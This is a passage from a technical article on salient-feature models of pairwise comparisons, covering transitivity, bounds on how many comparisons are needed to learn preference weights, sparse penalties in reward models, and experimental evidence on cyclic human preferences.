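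For two options, the model reduces to a rule that Frank Restle had published in 1962, which the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* set out. If v is the total value of a set of aspects, then

P(A preferred to B) = v(aspects only A has) / [v(aspects only A has) + v(aspects only B has)]

Aspects that two options share cancel out when the options are compared. Suppose two trips to Paris share aspects worth 10, and the first has an extra worth 2 while the second has an extra worth 1. The first wins 67% of the time. A trip to Rome that shares no aspects with either and is worth 13 beats the better Paris trip 52% of the time and the worse one 54% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, which requires Rome to beat the worse Paris trip at least 67% of the time.

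But the rule can't produce a cycle. A wins the majority only if its unique aspects are worth more than B's. The shared aspects add the same value to both, so A's total value must be higher too. Majorities therefore always follow total value, whereas in the salient-feature model they can contradict the true ranking.

### Salience theory in economics

Salience theory is closer to Bower and Balzano's model because it also assumes an undistorted utility behind distorted choices. In the basic version by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, a good with quality q and price p, both measured in dollars, has a true utility of q − p. Consumers give extra weight to whichever attribute stands out. One measure of how much an attribute with value a stands out from its average ā across the options is

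|a − ā| / (a + ā)

The salient attribute gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 1 there is no distortion. As δ approaches 0, only the salient attribute counts, much as in top-1 selection.

Suppose a shop sells a French wine with quality 30 for $20 and an Australian one with quality 20 for $10. Both have a true utility of 10. Price stands out more than quality, so with δ = 0.5 the French wine seems worth −6.7 and the Australian one 0. The consumer buys the Australian. A restaurant charges $40 more for each. The $10 price difference is now less noticeable, so quality stands out and the consumer orders the French wine.

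Top-t selection can't explain this switch because it depends only on the differences between the options, and the wines differ by 10 in quality and 10 in price in both places.

In a model by Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl, people overweight the attributes on which the options differ most in utility. Bordalo and colleagues object that this favors options whose advantages are concentrated in one attribute, while makers of high-quality goods clearly try to avoid weaknesses in any attribute. Top-1 selection has the same bias, since each winner in the three-answer example wins on its largest advantage.

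Selecting features by their effect on utility would solve the problem of units, because a weight times a difference doesn't depend on them. But the selection would then depend on w, and the loss would no longer be convex. Suppose a chosen item is one unit higher on each of two features, and raters use only the feature with the larger effect. Weights of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both give a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.47, but a convex loss would be at most 0.13 there. Top-t selection by raw differences keeps the loss convex, but the features it selects depend on the units.

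### Models without a true ranking

Machine-learning researchers have mostly modeled cycles without assuming a ranking behind them. In the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed in 2016, each item has a "blade" vector for attack, a "chest" vector for defense and an overall strength γ. The log-odds that A beats B are

blade(A) · chest(B) − blade(B) · chest(A) + γ(A) − γ(B)

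A cycle can occur even when each item's blade and chest are single numbers. If three items have equal strengths and (blade, chest) values of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 70% of the time. The strengths order the items, but in this model the rest of the formula doesn't represent a distortion of that order.

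The model has to learn these values separately for every item, so it can't predict choices involving new items. With ten-number vectors and 100 items, it has to learn 2,100 values, compared with ten weights for a salient-feature model with ten features. Its loss also isn't convex. Makhijani and Ugander report that the model improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry unless the vectors are long.

*Distinguishing Feature Model for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons* (Parhi and Rajkumar, 2023) also models selective attention. The probability of choosing one item over another depends on the feature that best distinguishes them. The features are unknown, so a neural network learns them from the choices. Three features can produce cycles of any length, but not every pattern of preferences. The model is meant to predict unseen comparisons rather than recover a ranking that the choices distort.

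A model that uses known item features doesn't have to imply a true ranking either. In *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (2017), Niranjan and Rajkumar compute the log-odds that one item is preferred to another from weighted products of one item's features with the other's. With ten features, the model has 45 separate weights before any restriction is placed on them, and some choices of weights produce cycles.

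In Makhijani and Ugander's own model, features decide by majority vote: the item that is ahead on more features after random noise is added wins. For the three answers above, this reverses the cycle. B is ahead of A on brevity and warmth, so it wins about 66% of the time with standard logistic noise. By the same calculation, A beats C and C beats B. We therefore can't tell from a cycle alone how people chose, but its direction can help us distinguish between explanations.

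Lee and Chen note that a global ranking is not well defined in their model, but they can still score each item by its average strength against a chosen group. Bower and Balzano contrast their work with some earlier work that ranks items by their chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In the three-answer example, A wins 55% of its comparisons on average, B 47.5% and C 47.1%. This gives the order A, B, C, while the all-features utilities give A, C, B.

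## How much more feedback is needed when raters compare on a few features?

A choice provides no information about a feature that the rater ignored. How many more comparisons it takes to learn the weights depends on which features raters ignore. If raters decide each comparison by a single feature, and use every feature equally often, the number of comparisons that is enough to learn the weights grows roughly as d² instead of d. But if raters always ignore the same features because those features don't matter to them, fewer comparisons can be enough than if every feature mattered.

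### The general guarantee

Bower and Balzano's Theorem 1 covers any known selection function, and their bound for the all-features model is a special case of it. Let z be the feature difference between two items, with the entries for ignored features set to zero. If pairs are drawn at random from all pairs of items, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ [4(e^b + 2 + e^(−b)) / λ] × √[(3β²d + 4β√d) log(4d/δ) / (6m)]

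The formula is the same as for the all-features model, but its constants now depend on the selected features:

- b is the largest utility gap between two items on the features selected for that pair. It can be smaller or larger than the largest gap on all features.
- β is the largest selected difference in any one feature.
- λ measures how well the selected differences cover every direction in feature space. To find it, take a vector v of length 1, compute (v · z)² for every pair and average the results. λ is the lowest average that any v can give.

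If λ is small, we can change the weights a lot in some direction with hardly any effect on the choice probabilities. If λ is zero, the weights are not identifiable and the theorem gives no bound.

The theorem also requires enough comparisons to meet two conditions:

m ≥ (3β²d + 4β√d) log(4d/δ) / 6

m ≥ 8(6η + λζ) log(2d/δ) / (3λ²)

The second condition ensures that the sampled pairs represent the whole collection. Each pair contributes the matrix zzᵀ to the curvature of the loss. η measures how much this matrix varies from pair to pair, and ζ is the most that one pair's contribution can fall below the average in any direction.

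For example, the three answers that formed a cycle under top-1 selection had selected differences of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and their largest selected gap was 1.5. The average of zzᵀ over the three pairs has 3 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so λ = 3. The other constants are β = 3, η = 18 and ζ = 3. For 90% confidence, the two conditions require 82 and 142 comparisons, and the bound guarantees a plain error of at most 0.1 after about 650,000.

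The large-sample approximation gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1 after only about 570 comparisons, so the guarantee is as conservative here as it was for the all-features model.

### What selection changes in the proof

The proof compares the noise in the gradient with the curvature of the loss. Neither calculation depends on where the inputs z came from, so the proof still holds when some of their entries are set to zero. The loss is still convex, the squared error still falls as 1/m, and the error bound still depends on the confidence level only through a logarithm.

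Selection mainly changes λ. The average of (v · z)² over d perpendicular directions v is the average squared length of z divided by d, and λ cannot exceed this. When raters use every feature, the squared length of z normally grows with d, so λ can stay the same as we add features. When they use only t features, the squared length is at most tβ², so λ is at most tβ²/d.

Top-t selection doesn't change β. The pair with the largest difference in any single feature always keeps that feature, even when t is 1.

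Selection also doesn't make it harder to predict choices on similar pairs. The earlier formula for E still holds, with the selected differences in place of the full ones. With ten features, 4,000 comparisons therefore bring E down to 0.1 whether raters use one feature or all ten. If a feature rarely decides a comparison, its estimated weight is inaccurate, but that weight also rarely affects a prediction.

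We need the extra feedback when we want to learn the weights themselves or the true ranking, which depends on every feature of every item. An error in a weight then counts in full, even if raters rarely use that weight.

### One feature per comparison

Bower and Balzano's Corollary 1.2 covers raters who use exactly one feature for each pair, so every z has a single nonzero entry. Each feature then has a value equal to the share of pairs that use it times the average squared difference on that feature in those pairs, and λ is the smallest of these values.

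If each feature decides one pair in d, and the selected differences stay about the same size as d grows, λ is proportional to 1/d. By Theorem 1, the number of comparisons needed is then of order d³ log d, because it grows as 1/λ², or d², and the noise term contributes another factor of d log d.

One factor of d comes from a loose bound on the noise in each feature. The proof treats every pair as if it used that feature, but only one pair in d does. In their supplement, Bower and Balzano correct for this by replacing β² with β²/d, which reduces the requirement to d² log d. (One line there has β²d, but the argument needs β²/d.) The all-features model requires d log d if λ and the other constants stay fixed.

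We can get the same extra factor of d by counting comparisons. Suppose selected items always differ by one unit and choices are nearly even. Only m/d comparisons provide information about each weight, so its variance is about 4d/m, and the variances of all d weights add up to 4d²/m. If every comparison instead provided information about every weight, with differences of the same typical size, each variance would be 4/m and the total 4d/m.

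Top-1 selection requires fewer extra comparisons than this calculation suggests when there are few features, because it selects the feature with the largest difference, and large differences are more informative. In the earlier example of ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared difference is 0.17 on a given feature but 0.55 on the most different of the ten. Each weight has a tenth as many relevant comparisons, but each of those provides about 3.3 times as much information, so the total number of comparisons needed rises about threefold instead of tenfold.

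The table extends this example to more features. It gives the number of comparisons needed for a plain error of 0.1, using the large-sample approximation and assuming nearly even choices.

| Features | λ with all features | λ with top-1 | Comparisons with all features | Comparisons with top-1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.055 | 24,000 | 73,000 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.0083 | 240,000 | 4.8 million | 20 |
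| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.00094 | 2.4 million | 423 million | 176 |

No difference in this example can exceed 1, so the advantage of selecting the largest one levels off. With many features, the ratio approaches d/6, and the amount of feedback needed with top-1 selection grows almost exactly as d².

Comparing on a few features instead of one removes most of the need for extra feedback. With ten normally distributed features, λ under top-t selection is its all-features value times the average share of the squared difference that the selected features account for. That share is 38% for one feature, 74% for three and about 90% for five, so raters need to give roughly 2.6, 1.35 and 1.1 times as much feedback as they would if they compared on all ten.

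### Features that raters rarely use

Raters seldom give features equal attention, and λ depends on the least-covered feature. Suppose again that selected items differ by one unit and choices are nearly even. Reducing the standard error of a weight to 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons that use its feature. If ten features share the comparisons equally, 4,000 are enough for all ten weights. If one feature is used in only one comparison in 1,000, estimating its weight that precisely takes 400,000 comparisons, of which 399,600 provide no information about it.

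The theorem's bound overstates how many more comparisons are needed when a feature is rare. The bound grows as 1/λ², so making a feature 100 times rarer raises the required number of comparisons 10,000-fold, compared with 100-fold in the large-sample calculation.

A researcher who knows the selection function can reduce the amount of feedback needed by choosing pairs in which the neglected feature stands out. But in some collections of items a feature never stands out, so no choice of pairs will help.

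This happened in Bower and Balzano's data on legislative districts, which describe each district by 27 features. Top-2 selection never picked either "var xcoord" or "circle area" for any training pair. Under the model, the comparisons therefore contain no information about these two weights, and the penalty on large weights sets both to zero. Bower and Balzano point out that both features also had some of the smallest weights in the all-features model, so they may not matter much. This is weak evidence, because the argument for selective attention is that the all-features model describes these choices incorrectly.

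### Is the extra cost unavoidable?

These theorems give a number of comparisons that is enough to learn the weights. Bower and Balzano don't prove a matching lower bound, so their results alone don't rule out a method that needs far fewer.

When each comparison uses only one feature, however, the factor of d² is unavoidable. If the weights can take any values independently of one another, learning them means solving d separate problems, and data from one can't help solve another. The total of 4d²/m from counting comparisons is therefore about the best any method can achieve.

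*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which Zhu and colleagues credit for their lower bound, also proves a closely related result. In its setting, d items each have their own unknown utility, so every comparison provides information about only two of the d unknowns. The paper proves that, once there are enough comparisons, the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least of order d²/m. The maximum likelihood estimate achieves this rate if the pairs are well chosen.

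Bower and Balzano's requirement includes a factor of log d that appears in neither this result nor the counting argument. The factor probably comes from their method of proof. When pairs are drawn at random, it does take about d log d comparisons for every feature to come up at least once, but for large d this is much less than d².

*Linear Models are Most Favorable among Generalized Linear Models* (2020) supports the same conclusion. It gives a lower bound on squared error for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression, and shows that ordinary linear regression matches it up to a constant. Noisy numerical measurements of one weight at a time would also leave a total squared error of order d²/m, so an error of this order isn't specific to yes-or-no choices.

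Some patterns of comparisons give worse scaling than d². Shah and colleagues show that comparing every item with one central item achieves the best rate, as does spreading comparisons over all pairs. If each item is compared only with its neighbors in a line, the worst-case squared error is between order d³/m and order d⁴/m, because errors add up along the line. Selected features can create a similar problem if no comparison isolates a single feature and the weights have to be worked out from a long series of overlapping combinations.

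### The top-1 simulation

Bower and Balzano tested Theorem 1 on simulated raters who used top-1 selection. They drew the items and weights at random in the same way as in their transitivity simulation, with ten features and 100 items. They sampled between 100 and 51,200 comparisons, doubling the number at each step, and repeated the sampling ten times.

The maximum likelihood estimate based on top-1 selection improved steadily with more data, and its error stayed well below the theoretical bound. The estimate based on the assumption that raters use every feature did not improve, because that assumption was wrong.

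Leaving out the two smallest samples, Bower and Balzano report a log-log slope of −0.154 for the error and −0.151 for the bound. The bound contains 1/√m, so its slope would be −0.5 if both axes used the same logarithm base. The reported slopes make sense if the horizontal axis uses base 2 and the vertical axis uses base 10. Doubling m lowers the base-10 logarithm of 1/√m by 0.5 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.1505, which matches the slope of the bound. Dividing the error's slope by log₁₀ 2 shows that the measured error fell as m to the power −0.51, almost exactly the predicted rate.

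The smallest samples were probably too small for the rate to apply. With 100 comparisons and ten features, each weight depends on about ten choices, and the estimates in this simulation had no penalty or limit on their size.

The simulation confirms how the error depends on m, but not how it depends on d, because the number of features was always ten. It also can't show what happens when raters neglect a feature, since all ten features came from the same distribution and top-1 selection used them about equally often. Shah and colleagues varied d in simulations of their own model, which drew pairs at random and used Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one. When they divided the squared errors by d², the results for different values of d converged on a single curve.

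### When most weights are zero

Raters can also care about only a few features in every comparison. A phone buyer, for example, may weigh only price, camera quality and software design. Only k of the d weights are then nonzero, and Yao and colleagues give a best possible rate of k log(d/k)/m for E² in this case.

The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of features. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is 54. The formula's k log(d/k) gives a similar figure, 46. Without the assumption that raters use only a few features, the figure would be d = 1,000. The constants in the two rates may differ, but the assumption could still greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed.

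Yao and colleagues prove that no estimator can beat this rate and that the maximum likelihood estimate with at most k nonzero weights achieves it. But finding that estimate generally means fitting a separate regression for every possible set of k features, which is impossible when there are 10²³ sets.

The practical alternative is to penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values, which makes the problem convex and doesn't require knowing k in advance. If the selected groups of features are not too strongly correlated, this method achieves a rate of k log(d)/m, which is nearly as good. Without that condition, the guarantee weakens to √(k log(d)/m), so halving E could take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. In theory, the penalty strength should shrink as 1/√m in both cases. In simulations with 100 features, the penalty strengths that gave the lowest errors were close to this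 scaling.

The constants are too large for planning, as with the explicit bounds for the all-features model. For the Bradley–Terry model with utility gaps of at most 1, the guarantee for the best estimator is about 1,300 × (k log(d/k) + log(1/δ))/m. With 1,000 features, ten nonzero weights and 90% confidence, this guarantee requires about 6 million comparisons for an E of 0.1. If we knew which ten features mattered, the large-sample formula would give 4,000.

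Sparse weights can be identifiable even when there are more features than comparisons. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a model in which each item has its own score plus a weighted sum of features. If k of the weights are nonzero, every set of 2k features must be linearly independent across the comparisons after we remove whatever the items' own scores could explain. The condition involves 2k features because two candidates with k nonzero weights each can differ in up to 2k places, and we must be able to distinguish them using the data.

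Liu and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the same kind of penalty gives every irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero, with probability approaching 1. For the method to find all the relevant features as well, their weights must be large enough to distinguish from noise. Unlike Yao and colleagues' rates, which describe the size of the error, these guarantees are about which features matter.

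### Tests on reward models

Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on human comparisons of answers from AI models (rm-static) and of answers written by people (SHP). Their gain of at least 3 percentage points with a frozen network came without tuning, because they set the penalty's strength by the 1/√m rule.

This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that people care about only a few features. The baseline was training without the added penalty, which overfits easily on such small samples. A penalty on the squared weights might have helped as much, even if every feature mattered a little.

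The smaller gain of 0.9 points from training the whole network comes from a curve fitted to the results on rm-static. It was the same for Llama-3.2-1B and for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Yao and colleagues also report the best average accuracy for each model, in percent:

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
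| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The penalty raised accuracy in all six cases, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. For comparison, moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 3-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 1.6 points on rm-static and 2.1 on SHP. The table probably overstates the penalty's benefit somewhat, because the researchers tried 13 strengths and reported the most accurate one, with no similar selection for the version without a penalty. However, the penalty improved accuracy over a wide range of strengths, so this selection can't easily account for the whole gain.

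Full training also makes the result harder to interpret. Whether the weights are sparse depends on the features used to describe the items, and a network that is still learning its features can change them so that fewer need nonzero weights. A short list of nonzero weights may then reflect how the network represents the items more than what the raters care about.

### When selectivity raises the cost, and when it lowers it

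Sparse weights reduce the number of comparisons we need because the ignored features don't matter, and we only have to learn that their weights are zero. In Bower and Balzano's model, a feature that a rater ignores in one pair still counts in the true ranking, so we have to learn its weight from pairs where raters do use it. The fewer such pairs there are, the more comparisons we need.

Selective attention can nevertheless reduce the number of comparisons needed when features tend to rise and fall together. Suppose thoroughness and length are the only features. In half the pairs the answers differ by (1, 0.9), and in the other half by (0.9, 1). If raters use both features, their choices depend almost entirely on the sum of the two weights. Raising one weight by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 would change each utility gap by only 0.05. If raters are nearly equally likely to choose either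 answer, reaching a plain error of 0.1 takes about 80,000 comparisons. Under top-1 selection, half the choices depend only on thoroughness and half only on length, so 1,600 comparisons are enough. This reduction is possible only if we know which feature decided each pair.

Raters can care about only a few features and also notice only a few in each comparison. Sparse weights then don't necessarily offset the extra comparisons that selective attention requires. Suppose only ten of 1,000 features matter to a rater, but any of the 1,000 is equally likely to stand out and decide a comparison. In 99% of comparisons, the deciding feature has a weight of zero and the rater chooses at random. If the items differ by one unit on the deciding feature, it takes about 400,000 comparisons to estimate each nonzero weight with a standard error of 0.1, even if we already know which ten features matter. If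 raters noticed only features they cared about, each of the ten would decide a tenth of the comparisons, and about 4,000 comparisons would be enough.

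## Do people choose in cycles, and does selective attention explain it?

Learning preference weights can take many more comparisons when raters use only a few features at a time, but this matters only if people choose that way. Cycles would be the clearest sign that the all-features model is wrong. Psychologists have looked for them since the 1950s and still disagree about how many of the apparent cycles are real.

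### Tversky's gambles and applicants

The early experiments found no clear cycles in people's preferences, so Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed choices to produce them. He expected some people to follow a lexicographic semiorder, which means choosing by the most important feature if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise by another feature. For example, an employer might choose the more experienced of two applicants if their IQ scores are within 3 points, and otherwise the more intelligent one. The employer could then prefer applicant B to A and C to B because of their greater experience, but prefer A to C because A's IQ score is more than 3 points higher.

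In the first experiment, students chose between these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighboring gambles differed by 1/24 in the chance of winning, which was hard to see, so Tversky expected people to choose between them by the prize and between distant gambles by the chance of winning.

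Eighteen Harvard students took a screening test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned toward this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, over five weekly sessions with other gambles mixed in. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak transitivity for five. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

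The second experiment used college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and spaced the new applicants to match the differences in ability that each student tended to ignore. The students picked the less able applicant in 78% of choices between neighboring applicants, but in only 4% of choices between the two at the extremes. The instructions may have encouraged this pattern, because they described ability as the most important factor but warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

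Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were. When he gave the original gambles to 36 unscreened students, 13 met his screening criterion. Only 6 met it when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 when he shrank the differences in the prizes.

### Changing one's mind without choosing in cycles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that such data don't show intransitive preferences. They describe a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Her rankings on the three days match those of the three raters in Condorcet's example, so over many weeks she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her choices break weak transitivity even though her ranking is consistent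 on each day.

A stricter test asks whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Of the three choices that make up a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), a ranking can agree with at most two. For any mixture of rankings, therefore,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is a form of the triangle inequality. The professor's choices add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy it. Top-1 selection produced a cycle among three AI answers with majorities of 82%, 77% and 71%. These add up to 2.30, so no mixture of rankings could produce that cycle.

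Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These proportions add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, but each comes from only 20 choices, so the sum has a standard error of about 0.17 and the excess could easily be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne had found that, with a correct test, only one of Tversky's violations of weak transitivity was significant.

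Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They updated Tversky's prizes for inflation and added two new sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as movie rentals. Each student again chose 20 times between every pair. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, only two significantly broke the inequalities, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce by chance. But both came from the same student, which would happen only about 4% of the time if they were unrelated false alarms, so this student may really have chosen in cycles.

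The study is good evidence against strong cycles but weaker evidence against mild ones. If a student chose each option in a cycle over the next one 65% of the time, the sum would be only 1.95 and the student would pass. The researchers estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations, but they drew these violations at random from all the patterns that break the inequalities, including extreme ones.

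### Replies and newer evidence

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) showed that the inequalities can hold even if a person never has a transitive preference. Suppose someone compares three options in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse cycle. Every round is cyclic, but the three majority proportions are 0.66 each and sum to 1.98, which is below the limit of 2, so the inequalities hold.

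Birnbaum therefore recommends examining the whole pattern of choices in each round and presenting every pair twice per round to measure random error. If a person has a fixed preference during a round and makes an error with probability e, their two answers to a pair will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%, whether or not the preferences are transitive.

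Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that successive choices are independent. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, answered that his tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and that their results did not replicate within the same participants. The two sides were closer on the main question, since Birnbaum agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak.

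Response times provide a different kind of evidence, because errors tend to be slow. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference and make more errors when they are nearly indifferent. Suppose someone picks x over y 60% of the time. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) proves that if x is also ahead when we count only the choices made within one second, two seconds or any other time limit, then the person prefers x on average, whatever the distribution of the random errors around that average.

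They applied this test to two earlier experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the loops of gambles for which response times revealed every preference, an average of 19% were cyclic in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same participant chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60% of trials, and the response times supported all three preferences.

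This is the strongest evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences. But it depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger, and the proof treats the choice probabilities and response times as known exactly. In the smaller experiment, each participant made only 20 choices per pair, so some of the cycles could still be due to chance.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) also reports violations of transitivity under the kind of test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People were much more consistent when the layout helped them combine the features of each option into an overall judgment. Tversky had similarly suggested that people tend to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare feature by feature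 when they see the features one at a time. Raters usually read AI answers as continuous text, so they may choose in cycles less often than people comparing tables of prizes and probabilities.

### Does a cycle mean that people ignore features?

Tversky pointed out that cycles can also occur when people use every feature but give large differences more than their proportional weight, so even a genuine cycle doesn't show that people ignore anything. Suppose raters square each feature difference and keep its sign. In the earlier example, answers A and B differed by (3, −1, −2) in accuracy, brevity and warmth, and the weights were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A beats B by 0.5 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.9. By the same calculation, B beats C by 1.3 and C beats A by 0.6. These raters use all three features in every comparison, yet they produce the same cycle as top-1 selection.

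Tversky proved that this problem is general. Suppose people compare options feature by feature, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add up the results. With three or more features, their choices are certain to be transitive only if each feature's contribution is exactly proportional to the difference.

Top-t selection can't explain Tversky's results, although his rule is a form of selective attention. Each step from a to e lowers the prize by $0.25 and raises the chance of winning by 1/24, so the ratio of the two differences is the same for every pair. Top-1 selection therefore always picks the same feature, whatever the units, and the choices are transitive. The same is true for the applicants, whose scores were also evenly spaced. To reproduce the cycles, the salient-feature model needs another selection function, such as "use the prize unless the chances of winning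 differ by more than 2/24."

The direction of the switch also varies. Tversky's participants favored the larger prize in small steps and the better chance of winning in large ones, while the participant in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example did the reverse. A researcher who doesn't know which feature a person will neglect in small steps must also learn that from the choices.

Some cycles may have nothing to do with attention. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each amount equally likely. A pays more than B five times out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, although all three pay $5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and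 found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences combined with random errors could also explain these choices.

Direct tests of Tversky's rule have given mixed results. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's gambles in which many participants predictably broke weak transitivity. A model in which people compare options feature by feature fitted most participants' choices very well, and many transitive patterns matched a simple rule of choosing by one feature. So transitive choices are also compatible with selective attention, if people always attend to the same feature.

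### Legislative districts

Bower and Balzano tested their model on judgments of how compact US legislative districts are. Aaron Kaufman, Gary King and Mayya Komisarchik had collected these judgments because the law treats compactness as something people recognize but has no agreed way to measure it. They found that most people agreed on a ranking when they ranked many districts at once, but that pairwise comparisons were very noisy. They suspected people used different features for different pairs.

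Bower and Balzano fitted the weights to 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, an average of 55 per pair. They then ranked districts by all 27 features and measured how well the result matched rankings people made directly. They chose the number of selected features, t, using separate rankings, and t = 2 worked best.

The table gives the average Kendall correlation with people's rankings. This correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. RankNet is the neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model. RankNet gives each district one utility but doesn't require it to be a weighted sum of the features.

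| Set of rankings | Salient-feature model | All-features model | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Shiny2 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| UG1-j1 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| UG1-j2 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| UG1-j3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| UG1-j4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| UG1-j5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The salient-feature model beat the all-features model on six of the seven sets. On average, it ordered about 68% of pairs as people did, compared with 60% for the all-features model. The model predicts this kind of improvement because it assumes that pairwise choices distort a ranking that depends on every feature.

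But the improvement could also have arisen because compactness is not a weighted sum of these 27 features. RankNet, which uses every feature in every comparison, also beat the all-features model on all seven sets, though its average improvement was about half as large.

Top-2 selection may also have helped for purely statistical reasons. Estimating 27 weights from 94 pairs is difficult, especially if many features measure similar things. Top-2 selection sets most feature differences to zero, which can make the weights easier to separate, as in the earlier example with thoroughness and length. It also removed two features from the model entirely. A fairer comparison would include an all-features model with a penalty that drops unneeded features. Bower and Balzano penalized only the squared weights, which shrinks weights but doesn't usually remove any.

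### Violations without cycles

Transitivity can be tested on 48 triples in the district data. Strong transitivity failed in 17 of them and moderate transitivity in 3, but weak transitivity never failed, so there were no cycles. If the triples were independent, zero cycles in 48 would be consistent with a true cycle rate of up to about 6%. Some triples share pairs, so the data allow for a somewhat higher rate.

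Some of the 17 failures may be due to chance. If B and C are almost equally compact, A should beat both about equally often, and sampling error alone will break strong transitivity about half the time. Chance probably doesn't explain the most striking triple, in which A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% and A beat C only 70%. The all-features model would predict that A almost always beats C.

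However, differences between raters could explain this triple without selective attention. Suppose 67% of people rank the districts A, B, C, 3% rank them A, C, B, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Everyone would prefer A to B, 67% would prefer B to C, and 70% would prefer A to C, as in the data. The finding that most people agree on a ranking makes it less plausible that as many as 30% rank C first, but we would need repeated choices from the same people to rule this explanation out.

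Bower and Balzano also found 20 pairs of districts that appeared in both the comparisons and the rankings. In 4 of them, most people chose one district in the comparison, but most rankings put the other higher. The salient-feature model allows such reversals, while the all-features model allows them only through chance or differences between groups of raters. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only 20 pairs and no separate test of the four reversals.

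A more direct test would use the fitted model to predict which triples break strong transitivity and which pairs reverse in the rankings. Competing explanations differ on these cases, but several of them could explain a better average ranking.

### Shoes

The second test used pairs of shoe photographs from the UT Zappos50K collection. People judged which shoe was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Some pairs were easy, such as a slipper and a high heel, and others were hard, such as two slippers. Bower and Balzano described each shoe by nearly 1,000 features that computer-vision software had extracted from its photograph. They measured how often each model predicted the majority choice, averaging over ten random splits of the data.

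| Attribute | Easy pairs: salient-feature model | Easy pairs: all-features model | Hard pairs: salient-feature model | Hard pairs: all-features model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
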